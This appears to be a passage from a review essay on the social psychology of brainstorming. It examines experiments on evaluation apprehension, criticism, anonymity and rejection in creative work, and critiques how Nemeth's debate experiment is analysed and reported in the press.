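The participants in Tübingen were schoolboys and psychology students who spent 15 minutes on problems they would not have to solve. A researcher presenting a proposal to colleagues has more at stake, which could make evaluation more frightening. The researcher also has months to think beforehand, so waiting a few minutes for a turn should matter much less.

The ban on criticism limits the results more seriously. It applied in all four experiments, and nobody criticized anyone. Diehl and Stroebe suggest that this may be why group members did not inhibit each other much. If they are right, fear could account for a larger share of the loss in an ordinary meeting, where people do criticize. So the finding that fear plays a minor part in brainstorming groups doesn't show that such groups can do without the ban.

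Later research partly made up for the missing quality ratings. Rietzschel, Nijstad and Stroebe (2006), in *Productivity is not enough*, compared real and nominal groups again and found that nominal groups produced more ideas and that their ideas were more original. This makes it harder to argue that real groups lose only weak ideas, although it doesn't show what the students in Experiment 2 left out.

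Diehl and Stroebe concluded from their results that people should first develop ideas alone and then meet to discuss and evaluate them. This is close to Osborn's sequence, except that the group judges ideas instead of producing them. Groups may not be good at judging ideas either. In the experiments that Rietzschel and Nijstad review, groups often chose ideas no better than the average of their own list, and preferred feasible ideas to original ones. People choosing alone had a similar bias, so leaving the choice to individuals would not solve the problem.

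### Experts and socially anxious people

In 1969 Collaros and Anderson tested whether people hold back when they think others in their group are more experienced. They told members of some groups that everyone else had worked in a brainstorming group before, told members of other groups that one unnamed person had, and gave the rest no such information. Groups in which everyone believed the others were experienced produced the fewest ideas, and groups without supposed experts produced the most. Members of groups with supposed experts also reported feeling more inhibited and more reluctant to offer ideas.

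Collaros and Anderson attributed this to fear of evaluation, but Diehl and Stroebe argue that it could be free riding, because people's own effort seems less necessary when the others are better at the task. They favored this explanation partly because it would also explain why Maginn and Harris had found no effect of judges on people working alone, who have nobody to leave the work to. But Diehl and Stroebe's own Experiment 2 then showed that evaluation can reduce output in people working alone, which removed much of the need for a common explanation. The questionnaire answers also fit fear of evaluation better, since people who leave the work to experts have no obvious reason to feel inhibited.

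Of the experiments on evaluation apprehension described so far, this one comes closest to the position of a newcomer among established researchers. The supposed experts said nothing discouraging and had no more experience than anyone else. Believing that the others knew more was enough to reduce output. The group missed out on the silent members' ideas whether those members were afraid or thought their ideas unnecessary, but the two explanations call for different remedies. A frightened member needs reassurance, while one who feels unnecessary needs a reason to think that a beginner's ideas are worth having.

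Some people hold back more than others. Camacho and Paulus (1995), in *The Role of Social Anxiousness in Group Brainstorming*, compared groups of four whose members were all high or all low in interaction anxiousness, a lasting tendency to feel nervous when dealing with other people. The anxious groups did worse when they brainstormed together, but anxious people did no worse alone. They evidently had enough ideas, but something about the group kept them from sharing them. The anxious groups did poorly whether members had their own microphones or shared one.

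Camacho and Paulus also formed groups with two anxious and two relaxed members. The relaxed members lowered their output towards that of the anxious ones. One anxious person may therefore reduce a group's output by more than the ideas that person withholds, because a quiet member makes saying little seem normal.

Researchers cannot randomly assign people to be anxious, so some other trait that goes with anxiousness could explain the result. The result is also less consistent than this experiment suggests. Bradshaw (1995), in *Role of Perceived Competence in the Behavior of Socially Anxious Persons*, a dissertation at Virginia Commonwealth University, cites two of his own earlier studies in which shy people produced fewer ideas whether they worked alone or in a group, possibly because people who brainstorm alone in a laboratory still know that someone will look at their ideas.

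For the dissertation, Bradshaw tried to help shy people by raising their confidence. He gave 104 women a sham test of creative problem-solving, then told each one, at random, that her ability was well below average, average or well above average. They worked alone but believed that a group would evaluate their solutions and then meet to choose the best. Hearing that they were highly able did not lead shy women to produce significantly more ideas, but it did lead them to speak longer than anyone else when they recorded a description of their best solution.

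## Expected judgment, stress and rejection in creative work done alone

The Tübingen experiments showed that people who expect evaluation produce fewer ideas, but not whether those ideas are worse. Teresa Amabile, a social psychologist, studied quality. Each of her participants made one thing, such as a collage or a short poem, and experts rated how creative it was, so a low score can't be due to producing fewer ideas. Nobody criticized the participants while they worked. They only expected to be judged, and the judgment could have been favorable.

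### Amabile's collages and poems

In 1979 Amabile asked undergraduate women to make collages and told some of them that experts would evaluate their work. According to Amabile's later summary (1985), artists judged these women's collages less creative than those of women who expected no evaluation.

Amabile then ran two more experiments with Phyllis Goldfarb and Shereen Brackfield at Brandeis University. *Social Influences on Creativity* (Amabile, 1984) describes them in full, and the journal version followed in 1990.

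In the poem experiment, 48 female students signed up for what they thought was a study of handwriting. Each had 20 minutes to write a five-line poem in a set form, with "Joy" as its first and last line. Half were told that expert judges would rate the poem and that they would receive a copy of the evaluation by post. Within each half, half the students worked alone and half sat in circles of four. Ten poets later rated the poems for creativity on a 40-point scale.

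In the collage experiment, 40 women had 15 minutes to make a collage that conveyed "silliness", supposedly as part of a study of mood. Half the women expected that, before they left, four art students would evaluate their collages. Half of each group also believed that people could see them through a one-way mirror. The experimenter told those who did not expect evaluation that the people behind the mirror were students getting used to the dark before a vision experiment. Ten artists rated the collages.

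| Task and setting | No evaluation expected | Evaluation expected |
|---|---|---|
| Poem, alone | 22.5 | 17.3 |
| Poem, beside three others | 23.8 | 16.2 |
| Collage, unobserved | 24.3 | 19.2 |
| Collage, apparently observed | 20.6 | 17.4 |

Expecting to be evaluated lowered the creativity of women's poems by about *d* = 1.1 and of their collages by about 0.85. Both effects are large, but the samples were so small that the true values could plausibly be as low as 0.5 and 0.2. Working beside others made no difference to the poems. Women who thought they had an audience made somewhat less creative collages, but not significantly so.

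The judges used their own sense of what was creative, without criteria from the experimenters, and still agreed closely (the reliability of their combined ratings was .87 for poems and .93 for collages). They evidently shared a taste, which is a reasonable standard for judging a poem but would be a weaker one for judging a proposal that has to work.

The poem experiment has a small flaw. The promised evaluation covered handwriting as well as content, so some women may have put some of their effort into neat handwriting instead of the poem. The collage experiment did not have this problem and gave a similar result.

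### When the task comes with a recipe

The effect reversed in one condition of the 1979 experiment. Amabile gave some women specific instructions on how to make a collage that judges would consider creative. With these instructions, expecting evaluation raised the judges' ratings of the women's collages.

Amabile explains the reversal by distinguishing algorithmic tasks, which have a clear path to the solution, from heuristic tasks, which require some exploration. By her definition, only heuristic tasks call for creativity, so women who followed a recipe for a creative-looking collage were not really being creative, whatever the judges thought. On this account, evaluation should harm exploration but not the use of a known method.

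This explanation is plausible, but it makes Amabile's theory hard to refute, because anyone can call a task algorithmic after finding that evaluation helped. It is fairer to test the theory on another prediction. Amabile expected technical quality, which depends less on exploration, to stay the same or even improve under evaluation. It did not change in the later collage experiment, but in the 1979 experiment it fell along with creativity, contrary to the prediction.

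The instructions may also have raised the ratings directly. The meta-analysis *Testing Conditions and Creative Performance* reports that explicit instructions affect originality, more so when people have no time limit. The reversal is therefore better evidence that the instructions remove the harm of evaluation than that evaluation helps once people have them.

### Does evaluation work by reducing interest?

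Amabile argues that evaluation harms creativity by reducing intrinsic motivation, the wish to do something for its own sake. People under an obvious outside pressure, such as an upcoming evaluation, start to see the work as a means to an end. They then explore less, because exploring is worthwhile mainly to someone who enjoys the task.

The idea came from research on rewards. In *Perspectives on the Social Psychology of Creativity*, Amabile recalls a 1971 experiment in which Arie Kruglanski and his colleagues promised some participants a desirable reward. These participants produced less creative work and enjoyed the task less. In her 1985 paper, Amabile tested the role of motivation more directly, with people who wrote poetry or fiction. Some first read a list of outside reasons for writing, such as earning money or recognition, and their next poems were less creative than those of the other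 writers. Thinking about such reasons can apparently make work less creative even when nobody threatens to judge it.

But this does not show that evaluation harms creativity in the same way. If it did, women who expected evaluation should have enjoyed the task less. In the 1979 experiment, they generally reported less interest. In the poem experiment, they reported as much interest and enjoyment as women who did not expect evaluation, although their poems were much less creative. Women who sat beside others reported less interest and enjoyment than those who worked alone, but their poems were just as creative. The collage experiment found no effect on interest.

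Amabile points to two other results, but neither supports her account much. Women who expected evaluation were less satisfied with their poems, but their poems were in fact worse, so the women may simply have judged them correctly. The women most concerned about evaluation also made the least creative collages (a correlation, *r*, of -.41). But telling women to expect evaluation raised their concern and lowered their creativity, so the two would be correlated across the whole sample even if concern had no effect on the collages. Amabile calls the evidence "not overwhelmingly convincing".

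Worry explains the collage results at least as well as loss of interest does. Women who expected evaluation said they felt more anxious and tended to feel more distracted. They may have had less attention left for the collage, or may have chosen a safe design. Short questionnaires measure interest crudely, so Amabile could still be right that evaluation reduces it. The two explanations have different practical consequences. If evaluation makes people lose interest, they need work they care about, but if it makes them worry, caring more about the work could make things worse.

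### Boys and girls

All the participants in Amabile's evaluation experiments described above were women. Baer (1997), in *Gender Differences in the Effects of Anticipated Evaluation on Creativity*, tested whether the effect also occurs in males. He had 66 girls and 62 boys in eighth grade at a New Jersey school write a poem and a story as an ungraded exercise. Several days later, the students wrote another poem and story for a visitor, supposedly from the state education department, who said that experts would judge the work and that the students' current and future teachers would see the results.

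Published writers rated all the writing from 1 to 5 without knowing who had written it or when. The girls' average fell from 3.01 to 2.62 when they expected evaluation, while the boys' average barely changed, from 2.64 to 2.66. The difference between these changes was significant.

Every student wrote the ungraded pieces first, because Baer thought that students who had once expected evaluation would keep expecting it. Boredom with a repeated exercise could therefore have caused some of the drop. Boredom would have had to affect only the girls, though, which is possible but needs its own explanation. Baer chose this age because he expected differences between boys and girls to be greatest then, so the result may not apply to adults. Still, the result makes it risky to assume that Amabile's large effects hold for everyone.

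### What the pooled experiments found

Byron, Khazanchi and Nazarian (2010), in *The Relationship Between Stressors and Creativity*, combined 76 experiments that put people under stress. Compared with control conditions, slightly evaluative settings raised creative performance and highly evaluative ones lowered it. The less control people had, the less creative they were.

A later meta-analysis, Huang and Yu's (2025) *The double-edged sword of stress*, found a smaller role for evaluation. Experimentally induced stress had an average effect on creativity of *d* = -0.20, but the average for social-evaluative threat, the possibility of being judged unfavourably by others, was only -0.08 and not significant. Non-social stressors did more harm, averaging -0.45, and time pressure and physical stress each significantly reduced creativity.

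The small average effect of social threat combines results that differ by type of threat. Tests significantly reduced creativity. Expected evaluation of performance, the condition closest to Amabile's, tended to reduce it and competition tended to raise it, but neither trend was significant. Huang and Yu also counted how many elements of social threat each procedure contained. Procedures with one element raised creativity slightly but not significantly, while those with three significantly lowered it.

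The effects also varied with age. Competition reduced children's creativity but seemed to help adolescents and adults. Adults' creativity suffered most under time pressure and stayed fairly stable under other stressors, so a tight deadline may harm adult researchers' creativity more than being judged does.

Both meta-analyses suggest that mild evaluation is harmless or slightly useful and severe evaluation is harmful. Amabile's results don't fit this pattern well. Expecting an evaluation of a five-line poem to arrive later by post is a mild threat by most standards, but it produced one of the larger drops in creativity in this literature, so something other than the strength of the threat must also matter.

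### Rejection before the work

Akinola and Mendes (2008), in *The Dark Side of Creativity*, found that outright rejection increased creativity, contrary to what would be expected if severe judgment reduces it. They randomly assigned 96 people aged 18 to 25 from the Boston area to three conditions. In two, participants gave a speech and answered questions in a mock job interview before two trained evaluators. In the rejection group, the evaluators frowned, shook their heads and gave scripted criticism, for example that the speaker could be much clearer and more articulate. In the approval group, they smiled, nodded and praised the speaker. Participants in the control group spoke alone in a room.

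Everyone then had ten minutes to make a collage, which artists rated on an 18-point scale. The rejected participants made the most creative collages, averaging 9.4, compared with 8.4 in the control group and 7.7 in the approval group. Rejection raised creativity by roughly *d* = 0.6 relative to the control group and at least *d* = 0.9 relative to the approval group.

The benefit of rejection depended on participants' levels of DHEAS, a hormone that tends to be low in people with depression. After rejection, participants with low levels felt worst and made the most creative collages. In the other two groups, the hormone had no reliable relation to mood or creativity. Negative emotion statistically accounted for part of the link between the hormone and creativity, but Akinola and Mendes did not vary emotion separately from rejection, so some other reaction to the interview could be responsible.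 They suggest that rejected participants may have thought more deeply or tried harder.

The evaluators had criticized the speech, and their judgment was over before participants began the collage, for which the only instruction was to make something they found interesting. Amabile's participants expected the collage itself to be judged. The two results are therefore compatible. Rejection may leave a person agitated and eager to do better, while expecting the current work to be judged may make the same person cautious. A newcomer whose first proposal has failed could be in both situations at once, since the next proposal will also be judged. Neither experiment tested that case, or the case where the criticism concerns an earlier attempt at the same task and so includes information about how to improve.

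In *Outside advantage*, Kim, Vincent and Goncalo (2013) report three studies in which rejection also increased creativity, but only for some people. Those with an independent self-concept, who see themselves as separate from others rather than as part of a group, performed more creatively after rejection than after inclusion. The researchers attribute the gain to a mindset of being different from others. If they are right, rejection does not increase the creativity of people who mainly want to belong.

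### Exclusion outside the laboratory

A much larger body of evidence, most of it correlational, seems to contradict these experiments. Zhang, Lin and Sun (2025), in *Meta-analysis of the relationship between social exclusion and creativity*, combined 56 papers with 22,781 participants and found that people who experienced more exclusion were less creative, with an average *r* of -0.19. Only four of their 70 results come from experiments. In the rest, researchers measured how excluded people already were and how creative they were.

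| How researchers studied exclusion | Results | Average *r* |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaires about ostracism at work | 35 | -0.35 |
| Questionnaires about rejection in the family | 19 | -0.02 |
| Other measures | 12 | -0.06 |
| Experiments | 4 | 0.23 |

The negative average comes almost entirely from the workplace questionnaires. Being ignored by colleagues may reduce an employee's creativity by removing the conversations and help that creative work needs. But colleagues may also avoid people who contribute little, and an unhappy employee may give gloomy answers about both colleagues and work. In line with this last possibility, the relation between exclusion and creativity was clearly negative for measures of creative potential (-0.28) and creative behaviour (-0.23), but practically zero for measures of creative thinking (0.02).

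The four experimental results suggest a benefit, but they involve only 390 people. Three come from Kim, Vincent and Goncalo. The correlation was 0.52 in their study with 40 participants, but only 0.14 in the one with 78 and 0.17 in the one with 98, neither of which differs reliably from zero. The four results exclude the experiment by Akinola and Mendes, which would probably have raised the average.

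Zhang and colleagues state in their abstract that the type of exclusion made no difference, but their own breakdown shows an average of -0.32 for ostracism and -0.01 for rejection, a highly significant difference. Being left out for months evidently relates to creativity differently than being turned down does.

A few of the surveys concern managers who reject their employees' ideas, which is closer to criticism than ostracism is. Their results vary: Li Qing (2022) found a correlation of -0.50 between rejection and innovation at work, Cao and Luo (2023) found one of -0.12, and Xie Peng and colleagues (2023) found 0.10 and 0.22. The last two papers studied innovation that employees pursue without permission, so rejection may sometimes lead people to continue in secret rather than give up. In a survey of 608 graduate students by Xie Li and colleagues (2023), those who felt excluded by their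 supervisors scored lower on research creativity (*r* = -0.21), though supervisors may also pay less attention to students whose work disappoints them.

### Large effects and a small average

Single experiments found such large effects partly because many had few participants. With 20 people in each condition, as in Amabile's collage experiment, a difference must reach about *d* = 0.64 to be significant. If the true effect were 0.2, such an experiment would detect it only about one time in eleven, and would then overestimate it at least threefold. Journals' preference for striking results therefore inflates the published effects of small experiments most.

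Chance alone would rarely produce significant effects in both directions, however. The experiments also differed in whether people were told that their current work would be judged or received a judgment of something they had already finished. The choice of comparison matters too. Akinola and Mendes found that rejection helped more when compared with approval than with working alone, perhaps because praise made people complacent. Kim, Vincent and Goncalo compared rejection only with inclusion, so some of the advantage they found might have come from inclusion making people less creative.

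Averages also hide differences between people. The average effect of -0.08 for social-evaluative threat could mean that evaluation hardly affects anyone, or that it harms some people about as much as it helps others. In Baer's experiment, the average for all 128 students fell from 2.82 to 2.64, but the girls' average fell by about twice that much and the boys' average did not fall.

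## Planted critics, anonymity, and attacks on ideas or on persons

The experiments on expected evaluation and on rejection do not show what happens when people hear an idea criticized while they are still generating ideas. Feinberg and Nemeth's groups may have heard such criticism, but nobody recorded whether they did. To be sure that participants hear criticism, an experimenter has to supply it.

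### A critic in a typing group

In *Effects of Anonymity and Evaluative Tone on Idea Generation in Computer-Mediated Groups*, Connolly, Jessup and Valacich (1990) had groups of business students type solutions to their university's parking problems into a shared computer system. One member of each group was a confederate who entered either supportive or critical comments. Some groups worked anonymously. In the others, members met beforehand and their names appeared beside their contributions. In *Social processes and group decision making*, a meta-analysis of experiments on anonymity, Postmes and Lea (2000) list 72 students in 23 groups for this experiment, or about three students per group and six groups in each of the four conditions.

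*The Effects of Interaction Frequency on the Productivity and Satisfaction of Automated Problem-Solving Groups* (Connolly and Jessup, 1993) describes how the software worked. Each person saw the question at the top of the screen, typed a suggestion of up to five lines and sent it. The program then replaced it with a randomly chosen file containing the same question and someone else's suggestion. The person added a comment, sent that file and received another, so each file became a loose chain of ideas and reactions.

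With this procedure, everyone could type at once, so production blocking, the main cause of the group loss in Tübingen, could have had little effect. Critical comments stayed in their files, so the next person to read one was often not the person whose idea the confederate had criticized.

Anonymous groups with a critic produced the largest number of original solutions and the most comments overall, and named groups with a supporter produced the fewest of both. Groups with a critic therefore outproduced groups with a supporter on both measures, whether or not members were anonymous.

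In the coding scheme that Connolly and Jessup took over from this experiment, an "original" idea is any workable idea left after coders remove repetitions. The groups with a critic therefore had higher fluency. What Connolly and colleagues called rarity is closer to originality in the usual sense, and neither the average rarity of the solutions nor their average quality differed between conditions.

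Equal averages would still favour the critic, because the longer list should contain more good and rare ideas. But the experiment is weak evidence that the averages were equal. With about twelve groups in one condition and eleven in the other, it would fail to detect a true difference of *d* = 0.5 about four times in five.

The experiment also compared a critic with a supporter rather than with someone neutral. Members who keep reading that their ideas are good may decide they have enough. Groups with a critic would then produce more ideas even if criticism had no effect. Adding groups whose confederate typed only neutral remarks would have shown whether the criticism or the support made the difference.

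Groups with named members and a supporter were the most satisfied and thought themselves the most effective, although they produced the least. A manager who relied on members' ratings would therefore have preferred a supporter to a critic.

### Anonymity makes people more critical

In a second experiment from the same year, anonymity alone changed how members treated each other's ideas. Jessup, Connolly and Galegher (1990), in *The effects of anonymity on GDSS group process with an idea-generating task*, compared anonymous and named groups using the same kind of software, a group decision support system (GDSS). Anonymous members wrote more comments, were more critical and probing, and were more likely to embellish others' ideas.

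Postmes and Lea converted the results of both experiments into correlations between anonymity and each outcome and combined them with those of other studies. Their meta-analysis covers 12 studies with 1,432 participants in 332 groups. In the table, a positive correlation means that anonymous groups had more of the outcome than named groups. By convention, a correlation of 0.1 is small, 0.3 is medium and 0.5 is large.

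| Effect of anonymity (*r*) on | Connolly and colleagues (23 groups) | Jessup and colleagues (20 groups) | All studies that measured it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of solutions | 0.26 | -0.05 | 0.12 |
| Number of comments of all kinds | 0.35 | 0.66 | 0.17 |
| Number of critical remarks | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.51 |

Anonymous groups criticized much more than named ones but produced only slightly more solutions. The average effect on solutions was not significant even with 298 groups, and it may be an overestimate, because two of the ten results in the average count arguments made by a dissenting minority in a discussion, and one of those is the largest of the ten (0.50). Anonymity had no effect on the quality of decisions (-0.02) or on satisfaction (-0.01). In the three studies that measured perceived effectiveness, members of anonymous groups rated their sessions as less effective (-0.28).

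However, a count of solutions may miss some of the benefit of anonymity, because an idea that several people have improved still counts as one. In the experiment by Jessup and colleagues, anonymous members embellished one another's ideas more, as Osborn's fourth rule recommends.

The effect of anonymity on criticism varied a good deal between studies and seems to depend on whether group members can see each other. The correlation between anonymity and critical remarks averaged 0.68 when they could and 0.19 when they could not. Jessup and Tansik tested this directly in 1991 and found that anonymity made people in the same room more critical but people in separate places less critical.

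Postmes and Lea suggest that anonymous members were critical because they found the system irritating. They note that the studies with the most critical remarks were also those whose participants had the lowest opinion of the system (*r* = -.97). Psychologists had often explained the rudeness of anonymous people by deindividuation, a state in which people lose self-awareness and stop caring about social norms. Postmes and Lea argue that this cannot be right, because the people who were hardest to identify should then have been the most critical.

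That correlation comes from three studies, and three unrelated points would correlate this strongly about one time in six. The coding scheme is also a problem, because Connolly and Jessup list a separate category for comments about the system. Studies that used their scheme should therefore not have counted complaints about the software as critical remarks, though irritated people may also be harsher about ideas. Postmes and Lea make a stronger objection when they point out that none of the studies looked at what people were critical about.

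Anonymity protects the critic as well as the person with the idea. One study in the meta-analysis, by McLeod and colleagues (1997), examined groups in which a minority disagreed with the rest. Anonymity increased the number of arguments from the minority, but it increased critical remarks against the minority even more (correlations of 0.50 and 0.79). Someone with an unusual proposal who asks for anonymity can expect to speak more easily but also to meet more opposition.

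### Criticizing the idea or its author

Connolly and colleagues used scripted comments that were either supportive or critical. *Conflict and creativity in groups* (2009), an article in the *Journal of Social Issues*, reports an experiment with three conditions: negative evaluations of an idea, negative evaluations of the person who proposed it, and no negative evaluations.

Groups were more creative and more satisfied when criticism was aimed at the idea than when it was aimed at the person who proposed it or when there was no criticism. This is direct evidence against Osborn's first rule, because the criticism came during the session. But it is evidence only against banning criticism of ideas, and a group that followed the rule would also avoid criticism of people.

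The ranking does not establish whether personal attacks reduce creativity. Groups that heard them were less creative than groups whose ideas were criticized, but this could mean only that personal attacks don't help. They were harmful only if these groups were also less creative than groups that received no negative evaluations.

Whether the original criticism was of ideas or of people, the other members made more negative evaluations of their own than members of groups that received no negative evaluations. More criticism therefore can't by itself explain why the groups whose ideas were criticized were more creative, since criticism also increased in the groups whose members were criticized. But members may have copied the target of the criticism as well as its tone. If criticism of a person led to more personal criticism, the groups where this happened would have spent part of their time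 quarreling.

The two kinds of criticism also differ in more than how much they hurt. "That scheme would cost too much" names a problem that somebody can try to solve, whereas "you never think about money" leaves the group to work out what is wrong with the scheme. Idea-targeted criticism may have helped because it was informative, because it was less insulting, or both. Separating the two would take a condition with criticism that is aimed at the idea but gives no reason, such as "that is a bad idea". (Feedback that people receive after they have finished a task raises the same distinction, but they can no longer respond to it within the session.)

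Satisfaction seems to have moved in opposite directions in the two experiments with scripted criticism, since the most satisfied groups in 1990 were those with a supporter. But the 1990 experiment compared criticism with praise, while the 2009 experiment compared it with the absence of negative evaluations. People may prefer praise to criticism of their ideas and still prefer such criticism to a session in which nobody objects to anything.

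### Why the critic's groups produced more

Connolly and Jessup cite the 1990 experiment as evidence that "intellectual prodding" helps people produce ideas. An objection gives the next reader a problem to solve. Suppose a student proposes a multi-storey car park and the critic replies that the university can't afford one. The next student may suggest charging for permits or running a bus from a cheaper site outside town, which nobody would have needed to think of if everyone had liked the car park.

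Anonymity might have worked differently, by protecting members from being judged for a bad suggestion. Members who cannot be identified have less reason to hold back an idea they are unsure of, and an objection to it does not embarrass them in front of the others.

The order of the four conditions fits the first explanation better. The named groups with a supporter produced the least, whereas the named groups with a critic should have done so if criticism mainly frightened people whose names were on their ideas. The critic's advantage therefore did not depend on anonymity, although anonymity may have increased it.

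Anonymity also seems to add little by itself. Its average correlation with the number of solutions is 0.12, equivalent to a *d* of about 0.24, whereas students in Tübingen who expected evaluation produced about 45 per cent fewer ideas. The experiments on anonymity probably removed only a small part of the fear of being judged. Most put students together in temporary groups for no more than 30 or 40 minutes, so a poor suggestion could hardly damage anyone's reputation. Hiding names from the group also doesn't remove the fear of judges outside it. In their 1993 experiment, which used the same parking problem, Connolly and Jessup told students that a panel of experts would eventually rate their plans.

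The largest result in favour of anonymity for idea generation itself (*r* = 0.37, with 60 groups) comes from Cooper and colleagues (1998), where identified contributions were labelled only with a terminal number. Postmes and Lea infer that whether members can tell one source from another may matter more than whether they know who wrote something. If so, even a pseudonym may make people cautious, because others can tell that two poor ideas came from the same person.

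But the prodding explanation doesn't fully fit the evidence either. If objections prompt new ideas, then anonymous groups, which object much more, should also have many more ideas, and on average they don't. In the experiment by Jessup and colleagues, members criticized far more when they were anonymous but had no more solutions, although with only 20 groups the experiment could have missed a fair-sized gain. Perhaps anonymity has a drawback that cancels the benefit, such as loafing, which Jessup, Connolly and Tansik (1990) include in their account of anonymous groups in *Toward a Theory of Automated Group Work*. People whose contributions nobody can trace do have a reason to leave the work to others. Or the ordinary members' objections may have been less useful than those the experimenters wrote for a confederate.

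Connolly and Jessup's 1993 experiment, which had no planted critic, shows why the number of objections is a poor guide. Groups of three students worked for 40 minutes and exchanged their files either every two minutes or every ten. The researchers compared them with nominal groups.

| Average per group of three | Nominal groups | Exchange every 10 minutes | Exchange every 2 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
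| Comments of all kinds | 52.4 | 50.1 | 104.3 |
| Critical comments | 2.3 | 8.1 | 16.7 |
| Supportive comments | 5.5 | 10.4 | 23.3 |
| Different workable ideas | 24.4 | 16.7 | 29.6 |

Groups that exchanged files more frequently wrote twice as much criticism and produced far more ideas. But they also wrote twice as much of nearly everything else, and criticism made up about 16 per cent of the comments at both rates of exchange. Criticism and ideas both increased because members were reading and writing more, so the increases don't show that one caused the other.

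The nominal groups had almost no criticism, and they did not produce significantly fewer ideas than the fastest groups. People can evidently produce many ideas without criticism. This comparison is rough, because Connolly and Jessup assembled all thirty nominal groups from the same twelve people.

The prodding explanation would fit more of the evidence if it covered only objections to ideas. This version agrees with the 2009 experiment, where criticism of ideas was associated with greater creativity than criticism of people. It may also explain why combining anonymity with a critic was productive in 1990. A critic who does not know who wrote an idea has little to attack except the idea, and members who did not write it can answer the objection without defending themselves. Nobody has shown that this happened. An experiment could test the explanation by directing criticism at ideas in some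 groups and at the people who wrote them in others, with named and anonymous members in each. It should also include groups whose confederate makes only neutral remarks. If the explanation is right, anonymity should matter most when the criticism is personal.

Using confederates also carries a risk, because groups sometimes notice that one member is behaving oddly. Postmes and Lea describe a study in which group members spoiled the experiment by uniting against a confederate who had been told to stay noncommittal. A critic who objects to one parking scheme after another could provoke the same reaction. If so, some of the extra comments in the 1990 experiment may have been arguments with the critic, but arguments alone would not have increased the number of workable solutions.

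The choice of problem may also have made the critic's objections more productive. Researchers picked campus parking because students care about it and know it firsthand, so a student whose idea is criticized can draw on daily experience to suggest another. Someone new to a technical problem has fewer alternatives ready and may have nothing more to suggest after the same objection.

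## Nemeth's experiment on permission to debate and criticise

A planted critic guarantees that a group hears criticism, but telling people that they may criticize is much easier. Charlan Nemeth, a psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, tested the effect of giving this permission with colleagues in the United States and France. The results are much too weak to prove that Osborn's ban on criticism is a mistake, though journalists and bloggers often cite the experiment as proof.

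### Three instructions

*The Liberating Role of Conflict in Group Creativity*, a 2003 working paper by Nemeth, Personnaz and colleagues, describes the experiment in full. The journal version followed in 2004. The researchers tested 52 groups in Berkeley and 39 in Paris. Each group had five students of the same sex, and most groups were all women. They had 20 minutes to find ways to reduce traffic congestion in their region. One member of each group, picked at random, wrote down every idea and took no part in the discussion.

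The experimenter told all groups to "come up with as many good solutions as you can". Groups in the minimal condition received no other instructions. The other groups were also told that the best way to find good solutions is to find many, and that they shouldn't be afraid to say anything that came to mind. The brainstorming groups then heard that most studies suggest "you should rule out criticism", while the debate groups heard that most studies suggest "you SHOULD debate and even criticize each other's ideas". What the debate groups heard was hardly true, since Nemeth and colleagues write that the ban on criticism had gone unexamined. Neither version included Osborn's fourth rule, to build on other people's ideas.

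| Average ideas per group | Minimal | Brainstorming | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berkeley | 19.78 | 23.65 | 24.82 |
| Paris | 15.50 | 18.29 | 21.00 |
| Both | 17.91 | 21.23 | 23.1 |

After the discussion, members privately wrote down any ideas they had thought of but not mentioned, and any new ones. Nemeth and colleagues calculated each person's "total production" as a quarter of the ideas from their four-person group plus the ideas they wrote down afterwards. Someone who added two ideas after their group produced 24 would score 8. Across both countries, total production averaged 5.79 in the minimal condition, 6.85 with brainstorming and 7.44 with debate.

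### What the invitation to criticize added

Debate groups had significantly more ideas than minimal groups in both cities. But permission to criticize may not be the reason, because the debate groups were also told that quantity leads to quality and that wild ideas were welcome. The Buffalo experiments also confounded a quantity goal with a rule about criticism. Brainstorming groups, which received the same encouragement but were told not to criticize, averaged 3.3 more ideas than the minimal groups, while debate groups averaged 5.2 more. Nearly two thirds of the gain therefore also appeared in groups that were not allowed to criticize.

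Only the comparison of debate with brainstorming isolates the instruction about criticism. Debate groups had 1.2 more ideas in Berkeley, 2.7 more in Paris and 1.9 more overall, but none of these differences was significant. The overall effect is about *d* = 0.3, but the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from one idea fewer to five more, so the experiment doesn't show that the invitation was useless either. Even a significant difference would not have shown whether the invitation helped or the ban did harm, because no groups received the encouragement without hearing anything about criticism.

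Debate significantly beat brainstorming on total production in the combined sample (*F* = 4.27, *p* < .04), but the analysis has a serious flaw. The degrees of freedom, which reflect the number of independent observations, were 58 for the comparison of group ideas but 244 for total production. This means that Nemeth and colleagues treated members of the same group as independent. But they credited each of the four talking members with a quarter of their group's list, so if a group had a good session by chance, the analysis counted it four times.

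The published figures suggest that the shared quarter accounts for roughly two fifths of the variation in total production between people who received the same instruction. Correcting the error would reduce *F* from 4.27 to about 1.9, which is not significant (*p* is about .18). In Berkeley alone, the difference was not significant even in the original analysis (*p* < .09), although Nemeth and colleagues later call it significant.

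The number of ideas people wrote down afterwards did not follow a consistent pattern. In Berkeley, members of debate groups added the most (2.06 each, against 1.68 after brainstorming and 0.92 in the minimal condition). In Paris they added the fewest (1.29, against 1.38 and 1.75), though the differences there were not significant. The Paris figures are also puzzling, because the degrees of freedom and the combined averages both imply 42 groups, not 39.

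Nemeth and colleagues conclude that encouraging debate seems to help people express "more creative ideas", but nobody rated the ideas. The number of ideas counted may also have depended on the instructions, because the recorders had heard them. For example, if a group argued about a bus lane and ended up with one that operates only at rush hour, the recorder would have to decide whether that was one idea or two.

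The experiment also did not measure criticism. Henningsen and Henningsen (2022), in *Considering the rules of brainstorming in untrained idea generating groups*, point out that the three sets of groups may not have differed in how much their members criticized each other. Students who have just met may stay polite whatever the experimenter tells them.

### The experiment in the press

Popular accounts usually say that the debate groups produced 20 or 25 per cent more ideas than the brainstorming groups. Both figures are close to differences between other pairs of published averages, but neither matches the difference between these two conditions.

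| Difference in ideas per group | Berkeley | Paris | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate over minimal | 25% | 35% | 29% |
| Brainstorming over minimal | 20% | 18% | 19% |
| Debate over brainstorming | 5% | 15% | 9% |

The blog post *Conflict, controversy and debate might improve your idea generation* (2016) reports a 25 per cent gain over ordinary brainstorming. *This is the secret behind top teams' best ideas* (Torres, 2017) states that the debate group produced 25 per cent more ideas than "the other teams". The figure is correct only for the comparison between debate and minimal groups in Berkeley.

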